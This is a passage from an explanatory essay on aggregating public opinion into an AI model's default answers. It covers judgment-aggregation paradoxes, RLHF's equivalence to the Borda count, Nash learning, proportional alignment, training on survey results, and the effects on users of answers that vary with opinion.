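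$$0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 66\%$$

support. The most popular answer is the same, so the majority default is unaffected. The proportional default voices the minority's view somewhat too often. A whole person's set of answers suffers much more, because the chance that all of someone's answers to ten questions are their usual ones is only about 35 per cent.

Wording causes a different kind of inconsistency, because it can push many people's answers in the same direction. In the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, far more Americans have supported higher spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". An assistant that matched both results would support more money for the poor in one conversation and less for welfare in the next. A developer could choose one wording, but the survey can't show which answer is people's real opinion.

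People's behavior in conversation can also contradict their survey answers, as it did for PRISM's participants. For example, someone might tell a pollster that AI systems should stay neutral on politics, and then rate a reply higher because it agrees with them.

List and Pettit's theorem assumes that each person's judgments are complete and consistent, which they admit is true of few people. They point out that this assumption makes the theorem stronger, since no rule can guarantee a coherent result even when everyone's judgments are coherent.

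### Settling some questions first

A group can avoid contradictions by voting on some questions and working out the rest from the results. In the tax example, a developer could let the public decide on taxes and spending, which would result in lower taxes, the same spending and a deficit. If the public decided on spending and the budget, there would be no tax cut, and if it decided on taxes and the budget, spending would fall. In each case the answer to the third question overrules two thirds of the population, so the developer decides which majority to overrule by choosing the two questions.

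Majority voting can even produce a result that everybody rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two out of three accept each condition, so a group that voted on the conditions separately would give up the pay rise.

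People also disagree about which questions come first. One person may decide what they think about taxes and spending and accept whatever deficit results, while another may start from the belief that governments must balance their budgets. Voters who know the order can exploit it by lying about their views. Suppose three judges will find someone liable only if there was a contract and the person broke it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only the contract and one accepts only the breach. If they vote on each point separately, a majority accepts both and the person is liable, but the judge who accepts only the contract can prevent this by voting that there wasn't one. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, prove that working out whether such a lie would succeed can be very hard for a computer in the worst case, though they warn against relying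 on this difficulty to prevent lying.

Endriss and colleagues also study a rule that doesn't rank the questions. It selects the consistent set of answers that disagrees with people's own answers the fewest times in total. This is one way to find a typical person's views. However, it gives no clear result in the tax example, because the three groups' views tie for first place. The result can also be very hard to compute when there are many linked questions.

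### Drawing a whole person

An assistant that follows the proportional default could draw one survey respondent for each conversation and give that person's answers throughout. In the tax example, it would express each group's views in a third of conversations. It would still say yes to each question two thirds of the time, but it would never endorse all three aims together. This would match the public better than a separate draw for each question, because the combinations of views would be right as well as the individual answers.

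List and Pettit's theorem doesn't apply to drawing a person at random, because it concerns rules that produce one collective view. Drawing a person doesn't combine anyone's opinions, so it can't introduce contradictions between them. It also gives everyone an equal chance of being chosen.

Survey errors can make a drawn person's answers inconsistent. If each answer in the tax example had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, about 8 per cent of the people drawn would appear to want all three aims. That is still far below the 30 per cent that results from drawing each answer separately.

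A bigger obstacle is that no survey covers everything users ask. When a conversation went beyond the respondent's answers, the model would have to guess what that person thinks. Jang and colleagues' tests with personas suggest that current models would guess badly. Users who had only asked for advice would also hear one stranger's whole outlook, including any extreme views.

### Discussion before the poll

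*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority opinions are consistent with each other when people can be arranged in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. If the number of people is odd, the person in the middle agrees with the majority on every claim. An AI that matched majority opinion would then give the same answers as one that imitated the average person.

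The three groups in the tax example can't form such a line. Each group gives an answer to one of the questions that neither other group gives, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

Discussion might help by leading people to agree on what they disagree about, even if nobody changes sides. List and Pettit mention this possibility but also note doubts that discussion brings views closer together. Broockman found only weak correlations between Americans' opinions on different issues, which suggests that the public's views are far from fitting along a single line. The state legislators he surveyed were much more consistently liberal or conservative across issues, so their opinions would probably be easier to combine.

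Discussion is also slow, and it changes which opinions the assistant matches. A few hundred people who have spent a weekend discussing tax policy may hold better-informed views than the rest of the population, but they are no longer typical of it. A developer who wants to reflect what the public thinks now would have to accept a less accurate match to get a more coherent view.

### Leaving some questions open

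The last option is to give up majority rule on questions that divide people, and adopt a view only if it has much more than half the public behind it. List and Pettit report that, for $k$ linked questions, contradictions are impossible if every adopted view has the support of more than

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the population. With three questions, this means more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of people can then reject any one of the adopted views, so at least one person must accept all of them, and a consistent person can't accept a contradiction. In the tax example, each aim has exactly two-thirds support, so the assistant would adopt none of them.

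For ten linked questions, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, and few contested opinions have that much support. List and Pettit think that a group with such demanding rules could rarely get anything done. This is less of a problem for an assistant, which doesn't have to pass a budget. It can explain that most people want lower taxes, the same spending and a balanced budget, and that they can't have all three. A user would probably learn more from that than from the answer any of the three defaults would give.

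Even with a high threshold, the assistant can endorse two aims separately but have no view on doing both. If 70 per cent of people want lower taxes and 70 per cent want spending to stay the same, as few as 40 per cent may want both. If a user asked whether the assistant favoured doing both, it would have to either endorse something that most people may oppose or refuse to draw an obvious conclusion from its own answers.

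## Can a model be trained to follow the majority or to match the spread of opinion?

Developers can train a model to follow the majority or to match the spread of opinion, but RLHF doesn't reliably achieve either. It combines raters' conflicting preferences into a single score for each response, so it works like a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rule is close to the Borda count, which scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to each of the others. The Borda count can reject the option that most people want.

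### The election inside RLHF

Suppose raters compare three responses to a question about income inequality. Response A recommends a higher minimum wage, response B recommends job training, and response C recommends job training in clumsier words. Fifty-one per cent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 49 per cent rank them B, C, A.

If 51 per cent of people prefer A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C, then B has the highest Borda score even though a majority prefers A. B wins 49 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 74.5 per cent. A averages 51 per cent and C averages 24.5 per cent.

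RLHF puts B first too. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response $y$ with score $r(y)$ beats a response $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who actually prefer $y$ to $z$. In the ideal case, the developer knows this share for every pair and can give each response any score. Training then chooses the scores that minimise

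$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the responses that the developer draws for comparison. The theorem is that these scores rank the responses in exactly the same order as the Borda count.

The proof is short. At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score $r(y)$ makes no difference to $L$, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. This gives

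$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big].$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for $y$, which is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. So one response has a higher $r$ than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

If the developer compares each pair equally often, the fitted scores in the example are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. The next table compares the model's predictions with the raters' real choices.

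| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every individual win rate wrong but correctly predicts each response's average. For example, A's predicted win rates of 33 and 69 per cent average 51 per cent, the same as its real ones. The model gets the most important comparison backwards because it can't give A and B scores that fit all the data at once.

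If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher. Adding C, a worse copy of B, reverses the result, although nobody has changed their mind about job training or the minimum wage. Halpern and colleagues consider this especially likely with language models, which often produce many versions of one answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but someone must first define how to measure similarity.

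An advantage of the Borda count is that it tends to favour responses that many people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. Critics reply that it favours bland answers for the same reason. Either way, training on raw comparisons would not give a developer a majority default.

The theorem also describes RLHF under ideal conditions. A real reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters, so raising one score may change others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first, which no standard voting rule would do.

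### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers simplify the data before they fit the scores. If 51 of 100 raters prefer A to B, they record only that A won. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A ranks first.

The Copeland rule is closer to majority rule, but it still differs from the majority default. For example, 40 per cent of people might rank the minimum wage first, job training second and a basic income third. Another 35 per cent might have the reverse order, and the remaining 25 per cent might rank job training first, the minimum wage second and a basic income third. Job training would win under the Copeland rule because it beats the minimum wage by 60 to 40 and a basic income by 65 to 35. The minimum wage would win under the majority default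 because it has the most first choices.

Recording only the most popular answer also discards information about the people who chose other answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters in practice by having 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's responses to prompts related to gender. About three raters scored each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as toxicity. The raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of responses.

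The researchers then prepared five versions of the toxicity ratings and trained seven models on each. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant of RLHF that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The next table shows how much each version changed the toxicity of the models' answers, so a more negative number is better.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
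|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and not just noise. Their results suggest a narrower conclusion, because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it reduces each response's ratings to one number, as majority voting does. Unlike majority voting, both averaging and keeping every rating let outvoted raters influence the result, which seems to be what helps.

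The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Keeping every rating left 5,475 ratings, while the methods that produce one rating per response left at most 1,761. Keeping only unanimous ratings left far fewer, which is probably why that method did so badly.

The method of handling disagreement among raters affected the models' toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. But the study measured only toxicity, as scored by another language model, and did not test whether the models' answers matched the spread of the raters' views. That would have been hard to test because the researchers set each model to give its single most likely answer.

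### How training sharpens a small margin

The last step of RLHF trains the model towards high scores. If it succeeds completely, the probability of each response is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability and $k$ is the strength of the training. A larger $k$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose that 55 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers and that the starting model gives both equally often. The Bradley–Terry model sets the difference between their scores to $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. The favoured answer's probability is then

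$$\frac{55^k}{55^k + 45^k}.$$

| Strength $k$ | With 55% support | With 80% support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 80% |
| 10 | 88% | 99.9999% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9999% |

At a strength of 1, the model matches the raters exactly. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use settings equivalent to a strength of 10 to 100. At 100, the model would give the answer with 55 per cent support practically every time.

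The starting model's tendencies can still outweigh the raters' preferences. If the model initially gave the favoured answer only 10 per cent of the time, training at a strength of 10 would raise this to 45 per cent, so it would still give the less popular answer more often. At a strength of 20, the favoured answer would reach 86 per cent. RLHF therefore approaches a majority default on a two-sided question only if the training is strong enough to overcome what the model learned before.

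Sharpening makes the Borda problem worse on questions with more than two answers. In the example where 51 per cent of raters put the minimum wage first, a model that started out giving each answer equally often and was trained at a strength of 10 would recommend the minimum wage less than once in 1,000 conversations. It would recommend the better-worded version of the job training answer in nearly all the others.

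### Turning the sharpening down

Training at a strength of 1, the obvious remedy, gives the starting model too much influence. If the starting model gave the favoured answer 10 per cent of the time, the trained model would give it only 12 per cent of the time, even though that answer has 55 per cent support.

Slocum and colleagues trace the difficulty to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which does two jobs with one setting. It keeps responses similar to the starting model's, and it keeps them varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, separates the two. It chooses the model $\pi$ that maximises

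$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_0).$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's responses, a measure of their variety, and $H(\pi,\pi_0)$ measures how unlikely those responses would be under the starting model. The developer sets $\alpha$ to control variety and $\beta$ to control the pull of the starting model. Ordinary RLHF is the special case in which the two are equal. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two answers, the trained model gives that answer with a probability proportional to

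$$\pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and a small $\beta$, the result is nearly proportional to the raters' preferences. For the starting model that gives the favoured answer 10 per cent of the time, training with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ raises that share to about 50 per cent. This is much closer to the correct 55 per cent than the 12 per cent from ordinary RLHF at a strength of 1.

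This works for two answers, but with three the scores still come from the Borda count. In the minimum-wage example, setting $\alpha$ to 1 and removing the influence of the starting model gives 58 per cent for B, 29 per cent for A and 13 per cent for C. Among the raters, 49 per cent put B first, 51 per cent put A first and none put C first. The model's answers are more varied, but B, the wrong answer, is still the most common, and C sometimes appears.

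The experiments mainly tested whether extra variety is useful. On chat prompts, Slocum and colleagues compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with raising the temperature of a DPO model, the usual way to get varied answers. Soft Preference Learning had the better trade-off across all nine combinations of a quality measure and a variety measure. It lost quality more slowly, while high temperatures soon produced nonsense.

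When models could try each school mathematics problem up to 128 times, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10 per cent on the hardest problems, because the models tried more kinds of solution. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On factual multiple-choice questions, Soft Preference Learning also made the models' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

Slocum and colleagues got the best results from a setting between ordinary RLHF and full proportionality ($\alpha = 1$), which they don't recommend for general use. They suggest that errors in the data may explain why the intermediate setting did better. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the preference dataset used for chat, and much of this disagreement is thought to be random. A model that matched this disagreement would reproduce the raters' mistakes along with their opinions. Some sharpening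 removes mistakes, as a majority vote does, but it also removes minority opinions.

### Nash learning

Another approach does without scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer imagines a contest between two models. Each answers the same question, and a randomly chosen rater picks the better answer. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that does best against its toughest opponent $\pi'$:

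$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that the rater prefers the answer from $\pi$. In practice, developers approximate this by having a model compete against versions of itself.

In a near tie, this contest favours the larger side. Suppose that 55 per cent of raters prefer the first of two answers. A model that always gives the first answer wins at least half its contests against any opponent. A model that matched the public would give the first answer 55 per cent of the time and the second 45 per cent. Against an opponent that always gives the first, it would win

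$$0.55 \times 0.50 + 0.45 \times 0.45 = 47.75\%$$

of contests, counting identical answers as half a win. Matching the public is a losing strategy, so training moves away from it, however small the majority.

Nash learning is a better route to majority rule than RLHF. If one response beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, a fully trained model always gives that response. In the minimum-wage example, that response is A, and adding the clumsy copy of B doesn't change the result. When majorities form a cycle, the model varies its answers, and in a perfectly balanced cycle of three it gives each response a third of the time. But like the Copeland rule, it would choose job training in the example where only 25 per cent of people put it first.

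Another reason to use Nash learning is unrelated to matching opinion. Comparisons don't show how strongly people feel, so any training method may choose a response that leaves people much less satisfied on average than another response would. Halpern and colleagues report that, when each rater supplies one comparison, Nash learning keeps the worst-case loss in average satisfaction about as small as any method can. The result assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which they make more mistakes when two responses are closer in quality.

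### Giving each answer its share

Kim and colleagues set out to train a model whose answers do follow people's first choices. They ask a training method to meet four conditions, which they call axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** If someone moves an answer up their ranking, the model doesn't give it less often.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one answer to another, the model gives the preferred answer at least as often.
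- **Population-proportional alignment.** Every answer that somebody puts first gets at least a guaranteed fraction of its share of first choices. A fraction of 1 would be a perfect match.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** A group can gain only a limited amount by misreporting its preferences, and the limit depends on the group's size.

RLHF and Nash learning fail the last two of the four conditions. Random dictatorship satisfies all four, but a developer can't implement it from pairwise comparisons alone, because those comparisons don't record anyone's first choice.

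The method of Kim and colleagues estimates first choices from the comparisons. Everyone who puts an answer first must prefer it to each of its rivals. So the share of people who put it first can't be larger than its worst result in any comparison. For each answer $y_i$, the method finds this upper limit,

$$u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y),$$

and then gives the answer with probability $u_i$ divided by the sum of all the limits.

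The match is exact with two answers, and also in the minimum-wage example with three responses. There, the worst results are 51 per cent for A, 49 for B and 0 for C, which are also the shares of raters who put each response first. C, the clumsy copy, does not distort the match because everyone prefers the original.

The method does less well when there is a popular compromise. In the example where 40 per cent put the minimum wage first, 35 per cent a basic income and 25 per cent job training, the limits are 40, 35 and 60 per cent, so the model would give the three answers about 30, 26 and 44 per cent of the time. Job training gets far more than its share because the method can't distinguish an answer few people dislike from one many people put first.

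The condition on manipulation addresses a weakness of RLHF. Kim and colleagues describe three groups of raters: 30 per cent rank the responses A, B, C, 45 per cent rank them B, A, C, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. The Borda count selects A. But if the second group pretends to like A least, the Borda count selects B, and that group gets its favourite every time. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises the chance of selecting B from 36 to 45 per cent, which is no more than the group's share of the raters.

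No method can match the spread of opinion and also follow the majority. Kim and colleagues prove that a rule which always picks the head-to-head majority winner can't guarantee other answers any fraction of their share of support. If 55 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, a model that follows the majority never gives the answer the other 45 per cent prefer. Kim and colleagues' method can be adjusted gradually from one aim to the other, and the developer has to choose the setting.

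They tried the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred RLHF's recommendations to a random film 78 per cent of the time and Nash learning's 77 per cent of the time, but both methods never recommended some people's favourites. With the proportional method, every film got at least about 49 per cent of its share on average, but people preferred its recommendations to a random film only 60 per cent of the time. Much of this drop is unavoidable, because a model that sometimes recommends a minority's favourite will please most people less often.

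The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on questions about favourite colours, using 1,000 simulated people and ten colours. Their method gave the worst-served colour only about 9 per cent of its share, though DPO gave it practically nothing.

A second test used general instructions and two simulated groups, one with 80 per cent of the population and the other with 20. When the groups differed in whether they wanted a friendly style, the guaranteed fraction rose from 0.38 with DPO to 0.50. When they differed in expertise, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. Another language model judged which group each response suited, which added errors. Kim and colleagues describe the results as initial evidence that the method can work at a larger scale.

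### What comparisons can't reveal

The proportional method has to rely on upper limits because pairwise results don't determine first choices. The next table shows two imaginary populations.

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | A 50%, C 50% |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | B 50%, C 50% |

In both populations, every comparison between two answers is a 50–50 tie, so a method that uses only these results must train the same model for both. But a proportional default should give B half the time in the second population and never in the first. More raters wouldn't help, since the percentages would stay the same. Kim and colleagues' method would give each answer a third of the time, which is wrong for both populations.

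The problem gets worse as the number of answers grows. If every comparison among $M$ answers is a tie, the safest choice is to give each answer with probability $1/M$. Yet half the population may rank one answer first while the other half ranks it last. That answer's proper share is $1/2$, so it gets only $2/M$ of what it should. With 20 possible answers, no method based on pairwise results can guarantee every answer more than a tenth of its proper share.

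Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. A tie may mean that nobody minds which answer the model gives, or that two halves of the population feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases.

Asking raters for slightly more information would help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out which kinds of preferences exist in the population and how common each is. Asking raters to pick the best of three responses can also be enough, and in the table above it would reveal their first choices immediately. The time a rater takes to decide may give some indication of how strongly they feel.

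A developer could also train several reward models whose combined choices match the raters' disagreements, then use a different one in each conversation. Each reward model would apply a consistent set of preferences, much like those of one person drawn from a survey. But different sets of reward models can fit the same pairwise results, so this doesn't recover the missing information.

### Training on survey results

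If a survey has already recorded how many people give each answer, the developer can skip comparisons and train the model on the percentages. Jo did this with the Pew questions in OpinionQA. For each question $x$ and answer $v$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{x}\sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\,\log Q(v \mid x),$$

where $P$ is the share of people who gave the answer and $Q$ is the model's probability of giving it. The loss is smallest when the two are equal, so the training aims directly at a proportional default.

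Jo trained the model on 70 per cent of the questions, used 15 per cent to choose the best version, and kept the rest for the test described earlier. The average Wasserstein distance in that test was 0.13 instead of 0.22. On the training questions, it was nearly the same, at 0.12, so the model had learned something more general than a list of survey results.

A simpler fix, choosing one temperature for the whole set of questions, reduced the distance only to 0.17. A separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but choosing that temperature requires the question's survey results, and a developer who had those wouldn't need the model to predict them. Temperature also can't change which answer the model gives the highest probability.

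The unseen questions came from the same polls as the training questions and covered similar subjects, so success on them is limited evidence of success on other subjects. Jo found that training on one topic helped with another only to the extent that the two were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. A developer would therefore need surveys on a wide range of subjects.

Short open-ended answers were harder to match. On the *Family Feud* questions, training reduced the average total variation distance by 7 percentage points on unseen questions, to 0.67, which is still a poor match. The share of questions on which the model gave no answer in common with the public fell from about 30 to 20 per cent. The training also unexpectedly made the model worse at creative writing, so a developer would have to check that training an assistant to match opinion didn't harm its performance on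 other tasks.

### What each method needs to know

All these methods need data from people who represent the reference population. They differ in what they need to know about those people's opinions.

| Method | What the developer needs to know | What the trained model tends to give |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on raw comparisons | The share of people who prefer each response in a pair | The response with the highest Borda score |
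| RLHF on majority labels | Which response in each pair most people prefer | The response that wins the most majority votes |
| Nash learning | The share who prefer each response in a pair | The head-to-head majority winner, or a mixture if there is none |
| Soft Preference Learning | The same shares, and ideally how much disagreement is error | More varied answers, in proportion to support if there are two |
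| Population-proportional alignment | The same shares, for every pair of answers | Each answer roughly as often as people put it first |
| Training on survey results | The share of people who give each answer | Each answer as often as the public gives it |

None of them requires the developer to know who belongs to which group. Kim and colleagues count this as an advantage over earlier methods, which needed labels such as a rater's political party.

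For questions that a survey covers, training on the results is the most direct way to get a proportional default. It could also produce a majority default if the developer set the target to 100 per cent for the most popular answer and 0 for the others. But surveys don't cover most of what people ask an assistant. For those questions, a developer has to start from comparisons between whole responses, which reflect style, accuracy and length as well as opinion. A rater may choose the response that recommends job training because it is better written, and none of these methods can distinguish that rater from one who believes in job training.

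## What happens when an AI's answers vary in proportion to opinion?

Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to follow the proportional default, and 60 per cent of the public supports a policy while 40 per cent opposes it. A user who asks about the policy in five separate conversations will probably hear both answers. The chance that all five support it is $0.6^5$, about 8 per cent, and the chance that all five oppose it is $0.4^5$, about 1 per cent. The chance of getting conflicting answers is therefore

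$$1 - 0.6^5 - 0.4^5 = 1 - 0.078 - 0.010 = 0.912,$$

or 91 per cent. Even a user who asks only twice gets conflicting answers 48 per cent of the time.

Such conflicts would be common, because the most popular answer had 60 per cent support or less in more than half of the combinations of country and question that Wu and colleagues studied. Even if opinion were split 95 to 5, five questions would produce a conflict 23 per cent of the time.

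### How often to draw a new answer

The 91 per cent figure assumes that the assistant draws a new opinion for each conversation. A developer could instead have it draw one for each answer or for each user. Across a large population, all three methods match the proportions of public opinion, but users would experience them very differently.

If an assistant picks a new opinion at random for each answer, in proportion to public opinion, it can contradict itself within a conversation. It may say it supports a policy and then, when the user asks why, argue against it. Few people would keep trusting such an assistant, although a user could estimate the split in public opinion by asking the same question many times.

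Drawing once per conversation avoids this, but users can start new conversations until they get the answer they want. Someone who opposes the policy has a 78 per cent chance of hearing the assistant agree at least once in three conversations, and can then quote that answer in an argument.

If the assistant picks its answer at random once per user, each user always gets the same answer. Forty per cent of users hear only opposition to the policy, and they find out that other people hear support only by comparing answers with them. Users would probably trust this assistant the most, although chance determines its answer just as much as in the other two cases. Its claim to represent the public is also the hardest for any one user to check, and in a small deployment the claim may be false. With 20 users, the share who hear support would differ from 60 per cent by at least 10 points about half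 the time.

### What conflicting answers do to users

An early version of ChatGPT gave conflicting moral advice without anyone intending it. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023) repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They started a new conversation each time and varied the wording, and the answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it.

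The researchers then showed each of 1,851 US residents one of these answers and asked them to judge a dilemma in which a runaway trolley would kill five people. In one version, someone could switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person. In the other, someone could stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

The advice shifted judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority's view. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still varied with the advice they had read. The analysis covers only the 767 people who correctly identified both the advice and its source, so the effect on less attentive readers may differ.

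*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence on decisions as expert advice, but it did not influence all of them. Decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant.

Krügel and colleagues call consistency an "uncontroversial ethical requirement" for anyone who gives moral advice. The proportional default is inconsistent by design. Its supporters can reply that an influential assistant is more dangerous if it always says the same thing. Suppose one user in ten adopts whatever view the assistant gives. Support for the policy would rise from 60 to 64 per cent under the majority default but stay at 60 on average under the proportional default, though a tenth of users would have got their opinion at random.

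Less evidence exists about trust, and most of it comes from questions with right answers. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) describes a small study in which people saw ten answers to the same prompt. Some participants who asked who invented the light bulb treated agreement among the answers as confirmation, and one said that frequent disagreement would lower their trust. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants' average confidence in their own answers was 4.20 when an AI system was inconsistent and 5.24 when it was consistent. The inconsistency had no reliable effect on their accuracy. Lower confidence might even be appropriate on a contested question, if users know why the answers differ.

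### Questions of fact

Varying answers in proportion to opinion does the most damage when a question has a right answer. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) consider a model asked whether the Earth is flat or round. In their figures, based on a 2022 survey of American adults, 80 per cent of people say round, 10 per cent say flat and 10 per cent are not sure. An assistant that matched these shares would tell a tenth of its users, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat.

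Wagner and Abend distinguish between how many people believe something and how likely it is to be true. Even if 10 per cent of people believe the Earth is flat, the evidence makes the chance that they are right practically zero, and a model that has learned the evidence should answer accordingly.

Varying the answers can be a mistake even when the proportions are the true probabilities. Wagner and Abend use the example of a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts heads will be right 70 per cent of the time, but one that predicts heads in 70 per cent of its answers will be right only

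$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

of the time. If the user wants to know the probability, the model should simply say "70 per cent".

Taking the proportions from written text instead of a survey adds another error, because people don't write down everything they believe. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of yellow bananas.

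Models already contradict themselves on some factual questions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) compares repeated answers to questions about computer security, including whether HTTPS, the encrypted protocol for loading web pages, makes a site safe. One answer from Claude 4.7 said that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and domain validation, a check on who controls the site's address. Another said emphatically that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality. Users who get conflicting advice may not know whether to act, or may choose the less secure option.

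However, a consistent answer can still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 answered 200 medical questions, each asked in five prompt styles. On 77 questions, it chose the same wrong answer every time.

A developer could limit the proportional default to questions without a correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. By that test, a question about the shape of the Earth has a correct answer, so the AI would not vary its answer in proportion to opinion.

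Many policy questions are harder to classify because opinions about them depend partly on factual beliefs. Suppose 30 per cent of people oppose adding fluoride to drinking water, a third of them because they believe a false story about a government plot. An assistant that voiced each opinion with its usual reasons would repeat the story to one user in ten. If it left out the reasons, it would still oppose fluoride more often because of the story. The developer could instead use an estimate of what people would think if they knew the facts, but then the assistant would no longer match their actual opinions.

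### Reporting the split

The assistant could say "about 60 per cent of people think so" instead of picking one opinion. A user who asked five times would get the same answer each time, and every user would learn that people disagree. Wagner and Abend prefer this approach even if every opinion is legitimate, because any single answer drawn from the public hides the variety it is supposed to represent. They would have the assistant say that most people believe the Earth is round, that scientific evidence supports them, and that a minority thinks it is flat.

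Reporting has its own difficulties. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the models are right. Listing every option is also impractical when the possible answers are long. But where a survey exists, a developer can take the figures from it, and the assistant can state the margin of error, which a user wouldn't learn from hearing only one opinion.

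The assistant could also describe the main positions without percentages, which is called Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train models to do this, in which a second model measures how similar sentences are to match viewpoints and calculate rewards. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a list of positions can create false balance by making a fringe view look as respectable as a well-supported one. They suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer. Wagner and Abend's distinction suggests that answers to factual questions need both, because "10 per cent of people believe this" could sound like a reason to take a flat Earth seriously if the assistant left out the evidence.

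An assistant that reports public opinion doesn't say who is right, so reporting is a default behaviour rather than a default view in the sense that the other three defaults are. The developer still has to choose the population, the survey question and whether to mention public support at all. Some users will take the reported figure as a recommendation. If a user asks which option the assistant would choose, it must either decline or fall back on another default.

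### Decisions and lotteries

An AI system that allocates a donated kidney can't divide it between patients. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness often requires a lottery in such cases. Some schools have used lotteries to admit students, and healthcare providers have used them to allocate COVID-19 treatments.

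Their argument relies on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. Someone has a claim to a good if fairness is a reason to give it to them. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to the first overrides the second patient's claim, whereas a lottery gives both a chance. Broome thinks someone with a slightly weaker claim should also get a chance, so he proposes weighting the lottery by the strength of the claims. Patients with claims of 0.6 and 0.4 would have chances of 60 and 40 per cent.

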